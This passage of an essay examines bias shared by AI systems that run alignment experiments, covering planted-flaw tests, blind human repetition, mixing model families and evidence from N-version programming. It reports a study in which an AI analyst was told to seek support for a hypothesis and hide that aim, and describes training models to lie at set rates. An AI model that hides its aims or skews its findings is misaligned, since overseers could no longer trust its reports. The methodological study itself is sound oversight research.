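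Planting the flaw at several strengths would reveal more than planting it at only one. Suppose a laboratory trains three models that lie on 0%, 5% and 20% of one type of prompt, and the executor's average estimates over many runs are 4%, 8% and 20%. The executor reports lies in a model that tells none, and its estimates rise by only 0.8 points for each additional point of lying. At 20% the two errors cancel, so a laboratory that tested only the third model would conclude that the executor was unbiased.

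Such tests have practical problems. Training rarely produces an exact rate of lying, so the laboratory would have to measure the rate separately, using many prompts and careful human scoring. A deliberately trained flaw may also be easier to find than an accidental one. And the executor must not know the answer in advance, as some of Bertran and colleagues' analysts did in pilot runs. To avoid this, Bertran and colleagues reversed the direction of the original hypothesis for a recent trial of AI-assisted programming. A laboratory could likewise keep its flawed models unpublished and change them regularly.

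Rewolinski and colleagues tested mainly one agent, using only tabular data sets that were already public. It is an open question whether planted flaws would expose the defaults of an agent that also chooses its own prompts and trains its own models.

### Have people repeat a random sample

A laboratory can compare its AI system's results with results that people produce independently. It draws a random sample from all its finished studies, including the unsurprising ones, and gives each study's question and resources to a different human team. The teams don't see the AI system's plan, code or result, and they work without AI help because an assistant could reintroduce the same defaults. The laboratory then subtracts each human result from the corresponding AI result and averages the differences.

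The number of repeated studies depends on the size of the bias and the spread of the differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level,

number of studies = (2.8 × spread / bias)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. If the differences between AI and human results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula gives these numbers:

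| Average difference between AI and human results | Studies that people must repeat |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 |
| 5 points | 32 |
| 3 points | 88 |
| 2 points | 196 |
| 1 point | 784 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as much work. Gao and Xiao estimate that the 164 human teams in the original finance project spent about 27 person-years in total, or two months per team for six hypotheses. At that rate, 88 repetitions would take more than 14 person-years.

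If the laboratory already suspects a particular default, it can reduce the number of repetitions it needs by repeating only studies which that default would affect. Suppose scoring refusals as "did not lie" adds 12 points, but only in the third of studies where training makes the model evasive. The bias then averages 4 points over all studies, and the laboratory would need about 65 repetitions to detect it. If it samples only from the studies with evasive models, it needs about six.

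People could also write only the analysis plan and leave the rest to a machine. This would quickly reveal missing options, though it would not measure the bias. If 40% of human researchers would score refusals differently from the AI system, the chance that none of ten plans does so is 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%. If only 20% would, the chance is about 11%. Collecting ten plans for each of a handful of typical questions is probably the most useful step in this procedure for the effort it takes.

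The expert check by Liu and colleagues had a different purpose. One coauthor examined cases that the AI analysts had already flagged, and could see their analyses while doing so. This is a reasonable way to find false alarms, but it can't reveal choices that all the analysts overlooked.

Blind repetition can't reveal errors that people and AI systems share. In the earlier worked example, the AI system had a bias of 0.5 and the human teams had a shared bias of 0.2. As the teams repeated more studies, the average difference between their results and the AI system's would approach 0.3. A laboratory that treated the human results as the truth would correct its estimates by 0.3 and still be off by 0.2.

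### Costs and blind spots

| Procedure | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executor records | Little to keep; about $3.60 per analysis to extract choices with ForkSCOPE | Any default, if one executor runs every study |
| Reruns with other executors | About $95 for 30 runs, at the median cost of a first-round run in Gao and Xiao's experiment | Errors that all the executors share |
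| Listing unused options | A median of $56 per paper for Gao and Xiao | Options that no one proposes |
| Known answers | 200 runs per data set for Rewolinski and colleagues, plus the cost of building flawed models | Biases that the test problems do not trigger |
| Blind human repetition | About two months per team in the finance project | Errors that people share with AI systems, and small biases |

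The dollar figures come from projects that used existing data. Alignment experiments often include training a model, so each rerun could cost far more. Keeping records and listing options would cost about the same as in the table, because neither requires new training.

A laboratory could use the cheap procedures on every study and have people repeat the studies that look suspicious. It should also have people repeat some studies chosen at random. The cheap procedures mostly find defaults that at least one executor has departed from or a model has listed, so repeating only the suspicious studies would leave out those in which every executor made the same choice and no model listed it.

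## Which mix of executors would guard against a shared bias?

A laboratory can also plan its studies so that its executors share fewer defaults. Adding executors helps only if they make different errors, and each way of adding variety changes only some causes of error. The table lists seven ways, ordered roughly from least to most change.

| What the laboratory varies | What changes | What stays the same |
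|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Random choices | The system's defaults, the brief, the tools and the method |
| Prompts or assigned personas | What the system looks for | Its defaults wherever the prompt is silent |
| Tools and scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) | Procedure and shared code | The model's training |
| Models from one developer | Size and some of the training | Much of the training data and fine-tuning |
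| Developers | Fine-tuning and each company's own data | Public training text and popular benchmarks |
| Humans alongside AI | How the executor learned to do research | The field's conventions, the brief and hopes for the result |
| Methods for the same question | Measures, data and sources of error | The definition of a good outcome |

The order is a judgement, because no experiment has compared all seven, and it has exceptions. Gao and Xiao's Opus and Sonnet agents made opposite choices about market efficiency despite coming from the same developer, and models from different developers can give nearly identical wrong answers.

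Changing the scaffold can also matter more than its place in the table suggests. Liu and colleagues had six AI analysts look for choices that could seriously change published cancer findings, and two of their models worked in two scaffolds each. One scaffold was a fixed pipeline that listed a paper's analytic choices, proposed alternatives and tested them one at a time. The other was the developer's own coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, asked directly to look for such choices. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 5 findings in the pipeline and 26 in Codex, with at most two in common. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 13 in the pipeline and 12 in Claude Code, and the counts for each paper imply an overlap of only three or four.

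By the same calculation, Codex and Claude Code shared six to eight findings, although their models came from different companies. That overlap is larger, but Codex's list was also twice as long as the one Opus produced in the pipeline, so it had more findings that could match. Changing the scaffold therefore seems to have altered a model's list about as much as changing the developer did.

A single analyst accounted for 41 of the 55 flagged findings, which is unsurprising given how different the lists were. This variety helps uncover analytic choices, because one analyst's objection is enough to start a check. It is weaker evidence that the analysts' errors would cancel in an average, because many of the flags were probably false alarms. The comparison also has only one list per analyst, so two runs of the same analyst might have differed almost as much.

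### Personas steer the answer

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to get varied results. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. They told the other two to find the strongest support they could, and told the more extreme of these not to mention this aim in its report.

The share of runs that found the hypothesis supported was higher under the most extreme persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the trial of AI-assisted programming. This was true for all four models. Results under the sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly, so most of the gap came from the most extreme persona's instruction to search for support.

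Varying the personas does not make the runs independent. Suppose 20% of sceptical runs and 86% of confirmation-seeking runs support a hypothesis. An equal mix gives 53% support, while 80 sceptical runs and 20 confirmation-seeking ones give 33%. The choice of mix therefore determines the overall level of support, and adding runs only makes that figure more precise. The errors of two opposed personas may also differ in size, so averaging their results won't necessarily give an answer close to the truth.

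A persona may also leave the model's starting point unchanged. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposite beliefs, and the agents moved apart only after their first round. On immigration, the final gap between the two sides' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The gap in statistical significance, measured by z-scores, was about nine times the human one.

Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4. A laboratory that gives the same hopeful prompt to models from five companies may therefore bias all five in the same way.

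Prompts are more useful when they assign methods instead of attitudes. A laboratory that knows refusals matter can have half of its runs use score A, which counts refusals as "did not lie", and the other half score B, which counts only honest answers. But it can assign only methods that someone has thought of.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, at least two of three versions will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

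In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

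Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

About half of all the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, all of the common faults involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers and classmates did not prevent them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers.

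Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual programmers' slips but miss misconceptions that many programmers share. If the same is true of research, the errors that remain after review will mostly be shared ones. Knight and Leveson also describe an earlier project that used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, so the "independence was syntactic only". Five rewordings of one brief by one researcher have the same weakness.

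Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while the expected number was 115.

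Programs shared failures even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems. Ron and colleagues trace most of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity had caused none of the shared failures they found. A vague research brief could likewise lead models from different companies to make the same mistakes, because they would all be working from the same brief.

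Voting still helped, because a vote among three programs removes an error that only one of them makes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. But the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently. Voting keeps an error that two members share, and the remaining 5,452 groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, no better than a single program.

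Many analytic choices have no correct answer, so these failure rates do not carry over to alignment studies. But the likely causes of the failures are also present in alignment studies, which involve hard problems, vague briefs and executors with similar training.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out mathematically when repetition can remove a shared failure. They consider k classifiers (programs that sort cases into two groups) trained on the same data set, and study the chance that all k get the same case wrong.

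If a classifier's errors come from random steps in its training, fresh runs help. Let q be the chance that one run gets a particular case wrong. Let ρ be an upper limit on the chance that the answer changes when the training sample changes but the random seed does not. If q is below one half, then for most training samples

chance that all k are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit for five runs is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. This holds for at least 90% of training samples.

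If the errors come from a gap in the data, fresh runs do not help. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to an unusual group and the training sample contains 100 people. The chance that the sample misses the group entirely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it does, training more classifiers on the same 100 people adds no information about the group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 460 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the classifiers fail.

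Shared pretraining, the general training that precedes fine-tuning, can have the same effect. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes every classifier built on it fail on some case. The chance that five classifiers built on five separate models all fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five are built on the same model, the chance is 10%.

Copies of one AI system resemble the five classifiers built on a single model. This is only an analogy, because the theorems cover classification and not the design of experiments. But it explains why changing the random seed or the prompt does little to make up for something the system never learned.

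### Dividing thirty runs among model families

The error terms introduced earlier (field bias F, executor bias E and run-to-run remainder R) make it possible to compare mixes. Suppose a laboratory can afford 30 runs on one question. F has a spread of 0.1, the biases of different model families have a spread of 0.3, and runs within a family have a spread of 0.1. If k families divide the runs equally, then

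typical error = √(0.1² + 0.3²/k + 0.1²/30)

| Families | Runs per family | Typical error, independent families | Typical error, biases correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Floor, however many families and runs | – | 0.10 | 0.25 |

These spreads are invented, but they show how little repetition achieves when most of the error is bias. A single run from one family has a typical error of 0.33, and combining it with 29 more runs from that family reduces the error only to 0.32. With a tenth of that budget, the laboratory could combine three runs, one from each of three independent families, and get a typical error of 0.21.

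The last column is less encouraging but may be more realistic, since correlations between different developers' models have often been around 0.6 or higher. At 0.6, 60% of the variance in the families' biases is common to all of them and belongs in F, so going from one family to five lowers the typical error by about a sixth instead of almost half.

The value of adding other families also depends on how the laboratory combines the runs. Suppose 28 of the 30 runs come from one family and one each from two others, and the families are independent. If the laboratory averages all 30 runs, the typical error is 0.30. If it first averages within each family and then averages the three results, the error falls to 0.21, because the 28 runs no longer dominate the average.

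### What could lower the floor?

Adding more AI families cannot reduce an error that they all make. Human teams who work without AI help can reduce the part of that error that only AI systems share, but not the part that comes from a flawed benchmark or from conventions that everyone in the field learned.

A second method can reduce some of the remaining bias. In the honesty experiment, every executor might use prompts from the same benchmark. Another method would have the models do real coding tasks and compare what they report with the log of what they did. If each method has a field bias with a spread of 0.1, and the two biases are independent, the floor falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

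When the families' biases are correlated, adding a second method could reduce error more than adding several families. Suppose the shared bias comes entirely from the method and a second method's bias would be independent of it, while each family's own bias stays the same. One family using two methods would have a typical error of 0.26, compared with 0.27 for five families using one method. But both methods can rest on the same mistaken idea of honesty. If both treat silence as harmless, neither will reveal that the training taught the model to dodge questions.

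Tests with known answers, by contrast, allow the laboratory to measure F and correct for it. If five families all overstate the effect of a planted flaw by about 0.1, the laboratory can subtract that amount from the estimates in similar studies. The correction becomes less reliable as the real question differs more from the test.

Knight and Leveson recommend against relying on chance to produce diversity. They point out that hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and then change the design. A laboratory could similarly list the analytic choices likely to change a result and assign different options to different executors.

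### The case for a single executor

Adding a second executor can increase the average's bias. If the two executors' biases are independent and the laboratory weights them equally, the average is typically less biased than the first executor alone only if the second one's typical bias is less than √3, or about 1.7, times as large. If the biases correlate at 0.6, the limit falls to about 1.2 times. A noticeably weaker model could easily exceed that. Giving it less weight would help, but the laboratory would need to know how much weaker it is. Cohen and colleagues also warn that diversity pursued for its own sake may only add wrong or arbitrary answers.

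Using the same executor throughout also makes studies easier to compare. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two training methods works better. If one executor tests both and overstates both gains by 0.3, the bias cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. If a different executor tests each method, and their biases are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, those biases alone give the difference a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42.

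This is a good argument against giving each executor its own share of the methods, but a laboratory can avoid the problem by having every executor test both methods. Also, using the same executor throughout removes a bias only if it affects both methods equally. Score A inflates the results of a training method that makes a model evasive much more than those of one that doesn't, so the refusal default would still distort the comparison.

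Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. A developer studying an unreleased model may not want to send the model's outputs, training methods or known weaknesses to a competitor's service. It could instead run another company's open-weight model on its own computers. In Liu and colleagues' fixed pipeline, the open model Kimi K3 flagged 17 findings, more than Opus (13) or GPT-5.6 Sol (5). A higher count does not mean the flags were better, but an open model can evidently raise its own objections.

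Human researchers are the scarcest resource, and repeating studies blind can take years of their time. They might do more good by deciding how to score evasive answers or by building tests with known answers, since one decision or test can improve hundreds of studies. A human team is also not always the better executor for a single study. In the earlier worked example, a consistent AI system had a quarter of the human team's squared error.

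### When is a second executor worth its cost?

A second executor is worth paying for when

reduction in the chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of the second executor

Suppose a training method's true gain is 0.3 below the level a laboratory requires. With the spreads used above and normally distributed errors, 30 runs from one family would wrongly indicate that the method meets the requirement about 17% of the time. Fifteen runs from each of two independent families would do so about 10% of the time. If adopting an inadequate method costs $1 million, the second family is worth up to about $70,000. If the families' biases correlate at 0.6, the chance of error falls only to 15%, and the second family is worth about $24,000.

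If the method's true gain is 1.0 below the bar, one family alone would almost never approve it, so adding a second family is worth less than $1,000. A second family helps most when the result could plausibly fall on either side of the bar.

For studies of existing data, cost is rarely a reason not to run extra analyses. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N independent versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as one, but language models have greatly reduced that cost. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each analysis, which took roughly 15 minutes, so ten more would cost about $17. A laboratory could afford that for every result that affects an important decision.

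When each run involves training a model, a reasonable rule is to add a second family if the first family's result lies within two typical errors (about 0.6 in this example) of the bar. The rule requires an estimate of how much families usually differ. A laboratory that has only used one executor doesn't have that estimate, so it should first use a second executor on a random sample of questions it has already studied.
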